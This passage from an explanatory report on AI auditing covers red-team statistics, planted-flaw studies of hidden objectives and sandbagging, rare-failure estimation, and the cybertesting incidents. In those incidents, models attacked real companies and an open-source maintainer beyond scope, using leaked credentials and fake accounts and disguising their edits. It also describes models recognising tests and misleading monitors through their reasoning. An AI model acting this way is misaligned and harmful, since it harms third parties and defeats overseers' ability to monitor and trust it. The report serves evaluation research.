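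| Evidence from one clean campaign | 3.17 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Evidence from five clean campaigns | 15.85 bits | 2.92 bits |

A safe model is nine times as likely as an unsafe one to get a clean result from Team A, but only one and a half times as likely to get one from Team B. Five clean campaigns by Team B are therefore slightly weaker evidence of safety than one by Team A. The teams would look equally good if compared only by their success rate against unsafe models, which is the same for both. Team B might be reporting failures in safe models because it counts trivial ones, such as a rude reply, or uses a judge that raises false alarms.

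Five clean campaigns in a row from Team B would also be very strange, since even a safe model would produce them less than once in 10,000 times. The auditor should check whether the team was doing its usual work before calculating how many bits of evidence the result provides.

If an unsafe model produces a harm on 0.1% of prompts, a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match one clean campaign by Team A. Kaur's argument therefore favours skilled red-teaming, but only if someone has measured the team's two rates.

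### Models with planted flaws

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that readers of any report of zero harms ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. The rule of three deals only with the number of patients. An auditor can test how thoroughly a red team looks by giving it a *positive control*, a model known to have the flaw the team is looking for.

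The bank's auditor could train a few copies of the chatbot to leak details under certain conditions, mix them with unaltered copies, and give them all to the red team without saying which are which. The share of altered copies that the team catches gives its detection rate. The unaltered copies give its false alarm rate only if they are safe, which the audit is trying to find out. Kaur acknowledges that the false alarm rate is harder to estimate.

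Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, by Marks and colleagues (2025). One group trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers during training. The group also trained the model not to reveal this. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then examined the model's behaviour, internal workings and training data. Three of the four teams found the objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. Most outside red teams don't have that access either.

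Marks and colleagues' teams examined a single flawed model, so their result can't be used to estimate the rate of false alarms. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included safe models too. A team of three or four people examined five models, two of which performed below their ability on certain tests. The other three had no such flaw, although some had odd behaviors meant to mislead the team. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the flawed models and flagged all three safe ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, it classified two of the five correctly.

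This team initially flagged 50% of the flawed models but a larger share of the safe ones, so a clean verdict from it would, if anything, have been evidence that a model was flawed. The detection rate alone would not show this. As Taylor and colleagues point out, five models are far too few to estimate either the detection rate or the false-positive rate.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's interests. Most of the models resisted admitting to the behaviour when asked. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it, and succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

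With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding the best tool, which used another model to generate varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for inspecting the models' internal workings helped less. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest. A company could therefore get an impressive detection rate by choosing easy controls.

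At these rates, a clean report from such an agent would be limited evidence that a model has no flaw. If an auditor notices a flaw 35.5% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean report provides 0.63 bits of evidence against a flaw. At 58%, it provides 1.25 bits, which would lower the chance of a flaw from 50% to about 30%. False alarms would weaken this evidence, and *AuditBench* can't measure them because every model in it has a planted flaw. A stronger agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably do better.

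Studies of planted flaws also show why repeating a campaign may add very little evidence. The figure of 15.85 bits for five clean campaigns by Team A assumes that the team's misses are random, so that a second campaign has a 90% chance of catching a flaw the first one missed. In *AuditBench*, however, the agent with ordinary chat found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a tendency to agree with mistaken users in only 17 of 64.

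In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), researchers planted errors in programs that predict whether patients will die or lose their independence, and a language model looked for the errors by sending queries. Eight of the errors reversed the effect of one factor, such as the patient's age. The language model found seven of them in all three of its runs and the eighth in none. An auditor who didn't know about the eighth error would have learned no more from three runs that found nothing than from one. A different method might have helped, since the researchers' comparison script found all eight.

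If an auditor can run five campaigns, using five teams with different skills is better than having one team start over five times. But even different teams may have read the same papers and share the same blind spots.

The detection rate is also uncertain with only a few controls. If a team finds the flaw in nine of ten controls, its estimated detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to almost 100%. With false alarms on 10% of safe models, a campaign that finds nothing provides about 1 bit of evidence that the flaw is absent if the detection rate is 56%, compared with 3.17 bits if it is 90%.

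Planted flaws may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of the kind they used can leave obvious traces inside a model. Taylor and colleagues think their deliberately trained models may be harder to catch than ones that developed the same flaw by accident. A team's detection rate on the controls could also be misleading if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them. It is probably safest to use several kinds of control and report the detection rate for each.

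### Predicting rare failures from smaller samples

Tests that find no failures contain more information than a count of zero suggests, because a prompt that didn't work once may have a small chance of working on another try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small chances to predict model failures that no one has yet seen.

They first estimate, for each of up to 1,000 prompts, the probability P that the model will respond in the harmful way. They keep the ten highest values and convert each to a score, −log(−log P), which rises as P rises. Then they plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is, counting the most dangerous of 1,000 prompts as one in 1,000 and the next as two in 1,000. Extreme value theory suggests that, under fairly general conditions, these points should lie near a straight line. Extending the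 line gives an estimate for the most dangerous prompt in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using automatically written requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A factor of ten is a large error in most fields, but it is much better than not knowing whether a risk is one in 100 or one in a million. They also found that the total risk can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous, because small chances add up over many prompts.

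The forecasts depend on prompts in the test and after release coming from the same source. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from one large collection. It may be roughly true of ordinary customers, whose questions next month will resemble this month's, but an attacker who learns a new trick will send prompts from a different source. The line must also stay straight well beyond the ten points used to fit it. Jones and colleagues tested it on at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the sample contained, and a popular chatbot may receive billions.

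It takes tens of thousands of answers to properly measure a failure that happens once in 10,000. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) reduce that number with *importance sampling*. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers much more often, sample from the copy, and then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. For example, if the copy gives 100 harmful answers out of 500, and the original was 2,000 times less likely to write each one, the estimate for the original is 100/500 × 1/2,000, or one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original repeatedly.

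They also found that a model's response to one prompt reveals little about its response to a reworded version. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make the requests more effective. For one request about spreading prejudice, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, from about one in a million to 19%. An auditor who had tested only the original wording, even thousands of times, would have thought the model safe on that subject.

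### Whether adaptive search escapes the bound

A good attacker can find a failure that random prompts would almost never hit, so adaptive search does better than the table of sample sizes would suggest. But if the search finds nothing, the auditor can't use its length or cleverness to put an upper limit on the failure rate without knowing how often it succeeds when there is something to find. Measuring that again requires positive controls.

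Kaur calculates that a harm ten times rarer takes ten times as many trials to rule out. She says her conclusions about rare harms would be weaker if someone showed that the number of trials grows more slowly with adaptive testing, because tests could then rule out rarer harms than her calculation implies.

Importance sampling comes close to doing so in a narrow setting. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a copy of the model step by step to produce a chosen event more often, while penalising it for straying too far from the original. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the training. Plain sampling would need around 100 billion answers to confirm a one-in-a-billion probability to within about 10%.

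Most of these events were simple, such as a particular word appearing in the answer, because the researchers needed events whose true probability they could calculate. The two models were also tiny by current standards. More importantly for an auditor, the method estimates how often a model fails on one fixed prompt, so the estimate doesn't cover prompts that nobody thought to try. Like Angell and colleagues' method, it requires access to the model's parameters, which a red team that can only send messages doesn't have.

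Someone also has to specify the failure in advance and give the training a signal that leads towards it. If the signal covers one way of deleting a database but not another, the altered copy may never produce the second. The estimate could then be far too low even though the samples would look consistent.

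## Whether test results hold for the deployed system

After four weeks, the hospital's auditor had found no remaining failures involving ordinary mistakes. But the hospital may use the assistant for years, on busy wards, with staff the auditor never met. *External validity* is the extent to which a result from one set of conditions holds under others. In an audit, it justifies inferring how the assistant behaves in use from how it behaved in the test.

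A test result may not hold for the deployed system, whether the model passed or failed. A model that passed may still fail on hospital wards because nurses run into situations the testers never tried. If a model gave a dangerous answer when the testers had turned off a filter that the hospital keeps on, the filter may stop that answer before a nurse sees it.

### Judging the whole from a part

Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for judging the whole of something from only a part or a simplified version of it. They think this error is especially likely in audits of AI companies because auditors tend to examine what is easiest to see.

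One such error is *portfolio blindness*, auditing only the most visible or best-behaved system. A developer may also have preview versions for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. The company that makes the hospital's assistant might sell care homes a version with no list of dose limits. The auditor's report on the hospital version would still be accurate, but a care home that read "independently audited" on the company's website would be misled.

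*Configuration drift* happens when the product changes after the test, even if the model stays the same. The company might change the instructions, relax a filter, add a tool or send some questions to a different model. Some changes affect only certain users or times of day. For example, the company might send night-time questions to a cheaper model, which a red team working office hours would never encounter. Test results are just as unreliable if the auditor tested a trial copy that never matched the product.

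A system can also be unsafe when each of its parts is safe on its own. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm as an agent that carries out many steps with tools. The same problem can arise when a model is connected to ordinary software. Suppose the assistant correctly recommends 5 milligrams of a drug, and the hospital's ordering program correctly processes every number it receives but treats those numbers as millilitres. Both products would pass their own tests, but if each millilitre contains 10 milligrams, the patient gets ten times the right dose.

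### Conclusions that expire

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion is valid, and want the conclusion to lapse automatically when an important condition no longer holds. They warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The hospital's report might limit its conclusion to one version of the assistant, with a named model, filter and set of instructions, and provide that the conclusion lapses if the company changes any of these or connects the assistant to the ordering program.

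It is hard to decide which changes to the system should void the audit's conclusion. The hospital updates its drug list constantly, so a conclusion that lapsed with every update would expire almost as soon as the report came out. But a change that looks trivial, such as a slightly higher threshold for a filter, could let through many more dangerous answers. The auditor could require the company to rerun the mistyped-weight questions after every change, and to commission a new red-team campaign only after a change of model, tools or safeguards. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division for whole companies, with periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as safety culture, extra reviews after releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

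A conclusion can also become outdated without anyone noticing. The assistant runs on another company's foundation model, which that company might update without telling the hospital. The hospital could ask for notice of updates in its contract. It could also send the assistant the same few hundred questions every night and investigate any sudden shift in the answers, although an update could change the assistant's behavior without changing its answers to those questions.

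### Failures that take many hours or many users

Some failures appear only after a system has been working for a long time, so a short test can miss them. In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application. For about the first 1,800 actions, the model attacked only the intended target. Then it came across a real company with a nearly identical name, attacked that company instead, downloaded its users' email addresses and deleted an account.

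Instructions can also lose their effect as a run continues. Anthropic replayed moments from a run by another model, Claude Mythos 5, and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped its attack 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. A short test of whether the model follows such instructions would have made it look much more obedient than it was in a run lasting many hours.

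Other failures can't be seen in any single conversation. Suppose two antibiotics work equally well for a common infection, and the assistant almost always recommends the same one. A pharmacist would approve each answer. But if every hospital in the region used the assistant, bacteria could become resistant to that drug much faster. Even seven skilled testers couldn't observe this. Brundage and colleagues say an audit should cover harms that emerge across society, such as addiction to AI. An auditor would need data on many users to assess these harms.

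Even a trial with real users can give misleading results. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, and it also validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and described what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

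Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but they hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured it. OpenAI relied on the good scores despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

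The user trial was weak evidence on this point because it measured approval, and people often like being flattered. A larger trial would only have measured their approval more precisely. OpenAI had also begun training the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial partly tested the update against the same preferences used to train it. An auditor in this position could ask the uneasy testers for the conversations that bothered them, work out what the conversations had in common, and test for that before the release. OpenAI has since said it will let such impressions block a release even when the quantitative results look good.

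### Cybersecurity tests that reached real people

Claude Opus 4.7's attack on the real company was one of four incidents that Anthropic reported from tests built by the same outside partner. The models had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a setup error had given it to them. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were in scope. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

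Claude Mythos 5's behavior worried Anthropic most. To solve the exercise, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. It spent hours trying to get an email address and a phone number to register. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, probably all owned by security companies that scan new software. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

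Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly concluded that the systems were real after only about 1 in 100 of its actions. It could recognise the evidence, but it interpreted it differently in the middle of a task that depended on the setting being fake.

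The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in July 2026, but this time the internet access was deliberate, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers wanted the agents to be able to download tools. They didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

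Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%). The runs weren't independent, because one agent left instructions on GitHub for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The 21% therefore shouldn't be read as the chance that a new run would include unsanctioned actions.

### What the replays showed

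Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if the situation had been clearer. When an agent's record of its work gets too long, the agent continues from a summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 statements, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it about the maintainer.

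With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 runs. They counted preparing an attack as continuing, so not all of these runs ended in an attempt to harm the maintainer.

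Six of the seven models in this comparison often kept attacking in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. Their answers and actions differed less when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model will do what it says it would do in an interview.

One result from Anthropic's replays of the PyPI incident was similar. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, evidence that the target was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without this evidence. But a single line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, in which 16 clear statements didn't stop the attack. The difference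 may be that AISI's statements were in a summary, while Anthropic's line was in the latest output, and Mythos 5 followed recent text much more reliably.

Replays are more useful for explaining a failure than for measuring its frequency, because each one starts after the model has already chosen a bad plan, which it might never have chosen in a fresh run. They can also show that a good result was lucky. An internal Anthropic model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, but it usually continued when the researchers replayed that moment.

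### When a model thinks it is being tested

A test may overstate the danger if the model concludes that it is in a simulation, because it may then do things it would avoid if real people could get hurt. If the model concludes that someone is checking its behavior, it may behave better than it otherwise would, and the test may understate the danger. Either conclusion weakens the evidence, and a model can reach both in the same run.

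AISI encountered this problem when it tried to find out how common the attacks were. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
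| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The newer Claude models appear to behave far better than Mythos 5, but they also considered much more often that they might be in a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from behaving better and how much from being better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because the model correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

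The two scores of zero also have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it judged an attack harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly ran into obstacles. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations, or GPT-5.5 in an easier situation, might have attacked. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low for another reason, since 153 of its 200 runs ended early when it reached its text limit.

Bad behavior in a simulation may still matter even if the model recognized that it was in one. In Anthropic's own simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had correctly identified at least part of the situation as fake. Anthropic is cautious about these rates, partly because the program running the exercises was trying to provoke bad behavior.

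The real incidents are a good reason not to dismiss such results. Mythos 5 attacked real systems while describing them as simulated, so a model that is willing to attack simulated targets can hurt real people if it mistakes a real target for a simulated one. Models can also make this mistake outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure that models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation 0.76% of the time during the company's internal use. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful actions as important evidence even when a model describes its environment as simulated.

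### Protecting people outside the test

Nobody at the open-source project had agreed to take part in an AI test. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases this depended on people being vigilant rather than on a technical barrier. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked did lose data.

AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Its testers must justify any internet access they grant, and open access is no longer the default. It is also adding controls over which addresses an agent can reach, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that each exercise can be solved by the intended route. In July, its general security monitoring raised an alert only after data had started to leave through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

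Clear instructions are worth adding too, but an auditor can't rely on them for containment, as the fading reminders and the three attacks under a "DO NOT ATTACK" heading show. Instructions also change what the test measures, because a list of forbidden targets may be the reason an agent leaves outsiders alone, and a customer might not write one.

Containing an agent makes it harder to test realistically. The lack of internet access is one more clue that the agent may be in a simulation, and a sandbox may reveal more than its designers intended. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in a sandbox had identified the institute by name, despite initial countermeasures.

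### Making test results carry over

Realistic scenarios help most when testers know which features of real use matter. Anthropic had tested its models before release, but never with a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its limits and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It has since added one, which should help it catch the same failure in future models. But the next failure may depend on a combination of conditions that nobody has thought of.

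To get realistic questions more easily, the hospital could have a few nurses send the assistant questions from their shifts for a month, while it continued to set doses in the usual way. The pharmacists would see how the assistant handled real requests without exposing any patient to its mistakes. However, the nurses might behave differently once they relied on the assistant, for instance by checking its answers less carefully.

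Anthropic studied three of the 2026 incidents in depth and found that the cyberattack filters on one of its public models would have blocked all of them, so testing the production configuration would have given different results. The attacks are therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do through that product. Tests without filters still matter for companies that run a model internally with fewer restrictions, so the auditor should report results for the two configurations separately. The auditor has to negotiate with the company being audited for access to the production configuration.

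Monitoring after release covers the actual users and the actual configuration, including changes made since the audit. It can find problems that only appear across many conversations, but unless it blocks actions as they happen, people may be hurt before it finds them. A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitor that reviews a model's actions afterwards, and it flagged only about 1% of them because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

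Removing the reasoning can also make the monitor worse. The same monitor caught the internal model's attack only because that model had written about the harm it caused, and flagged nothing when given the actions alone. A company would do better to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate anything either version flags.

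## Access, independence and reporting

An auditor needs the company's permission to switch off a filter, read a model's reasoning or test the version that customers use. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), safety testing depends on developers cooperating voluntarily with outside evaluators. A company that cooperates can still limit what the evaluators see, how long they have and what they publish. Readers who don't know those limits may draw stronger conclusions than the results support.

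### What black-box, grey-box and white-box access allow

Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into three levels. With *black-box* access, evaluators send inputs and see outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. *Grey-box* access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. With *white-box* access, they can see and change everything the model computes while producing an answer.

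| Access | What evaluators get | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs, and sometimes reasoning, earlier versions and copies without safeguards | The system can fail in a certain way, or a stated amount of prompting didn't make it fail |
| Grey-box | Word probabilities, filters' verdicts, some internal values, further training | How likely a rare answer is, and whether a little training brings out a hidden ability |
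| White-box | All internal values, the power to change them, direct tests of the filters | The model probably lacks a certain ability or hidden behaviour, with more confidence than prompting allows |

Black-box access can be much more useful to evaluators than an ordinary customer account. The company can supply a copy of the model that never had safety training, or turn off the filters around the model. Evaluators who have only the public product often can't tell whether a model can't explain how to make a weapon or just refuses to, and a new jailbreak could quickly overcome a refusal.

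Suppose the hospital's assistant has a 2% chance of answering a certain question with a fatal dose. A black-box tester who asks the question 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing that answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or number before it picks one, so a grey-box tester who can read those probabilities may see the 2% on the first try.

A *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, is harder to find. If the trigger is an unusual phrase, testers could send a million prompts without using it. Nobody can try more than a tiny part of the possible inputs, so a black-box result depends heavily on which ones the testers think to try. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that black-box methods are unreliable for detecting backdoors and jailbreaks,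 and that white-box access allows many more kinds of test. White-box testers can calculate promising inputs or change the model's internal values directly.

Deeper access doesn't guarantee better results, though. In *AuditBench*, varied prompting helped the auditing agent more than tools for inspecting the models' internal workings.

White-box findings also need careful wording. If testers get dangerous instructions out of a model only by altering its internal values, they have shown that the model contains the knowledge, but not that a customer could extract it through a website. The same finding is much more worrying if the model's parameters are public, because anyone can alter them.

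### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues treat information about a model and time to test it as separate kinds of access, because having a lot of one kind can't fully make up for lacking another. For example, a backdoor is very hard to find with black-box access, even if evaluators have the entire training dataset.

Developers can give evaluators information about a model's training data, deployment and safeguards, or the results of their own tests. If a developer shares its instructions to the model, evaluators can check whether the model doesn't discuss a subject because it lacks the information or because it was instructed not to. If the developer shares full transcripts of its own red-teaming, evaluators can also look for mistakes in its methods.

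In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, published AEF-1, a standard that sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. One condition is that evaluators have sufficient technical access to assess the characteristics they are examining. According to Charnock and colleagues, the standard recommends giving evaluators the system's instructions, information about its training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities, where relevant. It also recommends letting them train the model further if customers can. But AEF-1 doesn't specify when each method of access is necessary, so a company and its evaluators could both cite the standard and still disagree about what is "sufficient".

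The European Union's code of practice is more specific about time. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, whereas outsiders had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. But the developer may keep changing the model during a longer evaluation, so the version evaluators test may differ from the one it releases.

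Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three Access Levels, which are unrelated to the AI Assurance Levels for audits. AL1, which they consider the minimum under the EU code, provides basic information, at least 20 business days and black-box access with safeguards switched off on request. AL2 adds grey-box access and details of the company's test methods. AL3 adds white-box access, full internal reports and more time. In January 2026 they judged that leading developers could clearly provide AL2, but they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

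### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. Someone who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its design, and someone with deeper access might reconstruct its parameters. A dishonest evaluator could use a copy without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Outside testing also takes employees' time and can delay a release.

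Charnock and colleagues think companies can reduce most of these risks with methods from other industries. Evaluators can work on the company's premises or through an interface that keeps the model's parameters on the company's servers. They can also sign confidentiality agreements and use accounts that expire automatically.

However, a clause in these agreements that stops an evaluator from leaking a trade secret may also stop it from showing readers the evidence for an embarrassing finding.

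### Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

An evaluator can be independent in some respects but not others, so it helps to ask who pays for the work, who decides what to examine, and who controls what gets published.

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel classify evaluators by their relationship with the developer. First-party evaluators work in-house, second-party evaluators have a contract with the developer, and third-party evaluators have no contract with it. Under this definition, many organisations that companies call "third-party" are second-party. They may still be honest and skilled, but the developer could decline to hire them again.

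The hospital's auditor works for the buyer, so the seller can't punish the auditor for bad news. But a hospital manager who has already promised the board a new assistant may still want a favourable report.

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that an external team willing to recommend blocking a release often can't enforce it, while an internal team may never recommend it because of a conflict of interest.

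Evaluators that are independent of developers can still be criticized for their other ties. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for being close to effective altruism, a movement long concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. An evaluator could therefore disclose its donors and affiliations as well as its clients.

Control over publication can change what readers learn, even when evaluators have good access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, was given access to developers' most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which non-public information it could disclose. The published conclusions rest on unusually deep access, but readers can't tell how much the developers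 held back.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Much of the argument about access in autumn 2026 concerned *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late for some of the worst risks. A company may use a model internally for months before release, and safety during that time depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. An evaluator who receives only the finished model can't examine any of this.

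In September 2026 several leading developers committed themselves to giving evaluators access similar to an employee's. On November 16 OpenAI announced its first agreements, with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and the organisations' own statements set out the work:

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
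| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | METR sets its priorities within agreed limits |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo had four months and Transluce had six weeks, both longer than the 20 business days in the EU code. In January, Charnock and colleagues had found no developer that gave evaluators more than 20 business days. Goodfire's work on model internals also appears to have involved more access than they had seen outsiders get to closed models.

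The pilot was still much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who covers AI, agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, although he welcomes the programme and considers the partners credible. He thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might one day sell itself to the company it examines has a conflict of interest, even if turning down this offer speaks well of Goodfire.

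Apollo's publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, show how a compromise can work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless it establishes it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the report.

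*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo Research's right to describe such limits "meta-transparency". Readers won't learn what OpenAI withheld, but they can at least avoid mistaking a gap in the evidence for a finding of no problems. The right would be worth including in ordinary audit contracts too, since it doesn't require a company to reveal trade secrets.

### Reporting flaws from outside

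Some people who find flaws have no agreement with the developer. A student who discovers by accident that a chatbot reveals private data may not know whom to tell or whether telling them is safe. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a February 2025 policy brief from Stanford HAI, found that no major foundation model developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators, and that company policies often discouraged their work.

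Feffer and colleagues describe a case in which researchers made ChatGPT reveal some of its training data. The researchers notified OpenAI 90 days before publishing. OpenAI made the attack less likely to work only after the paper appeared. It also changed its terms of use to forbid such attacks, so anyone checking whether the fix worked would have had to break the terms.

In a 2025 paper, Longpre, Appel and 32 others propose a *safe harbor*. A developer would publish rules for testers and commit not to take legal action without evidence that a researcher had broken them. It would also provide a way to report flaws anonymously and discuss them while the company worked on a fix, which an email address alone doesn't do well. Companies that pay bounties for security flaws would extend them to other failures. A security-only bounty probably wouldn't cover the hospital assistant's error with the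 baby's weight.

They also propose a standard form for reporting flaws, in which the researcher would identify the system, give the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name any policies it breaks. For harmful outputs, they want statistics on how often relevant prompts produce them, so that a developer can tell common failures from rare ones.

A flaw in one system often exists in others. The hospital's assistant runs on another company's foundation model, so the long arguments that eventually get past its safeguards might also work on a bank's chatbot built on the same model. If the auditor tells only the assistant's seller, the bank may never hear about the flaw. If the auditor publishes immediately, attackers may exploit the bank's chatbot before anyone fixes it. Longpre and Appel want a central organisation to receive reports and pass them on to every affected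 company, much as computer security specialists coordinate the disclosure of software flaws.

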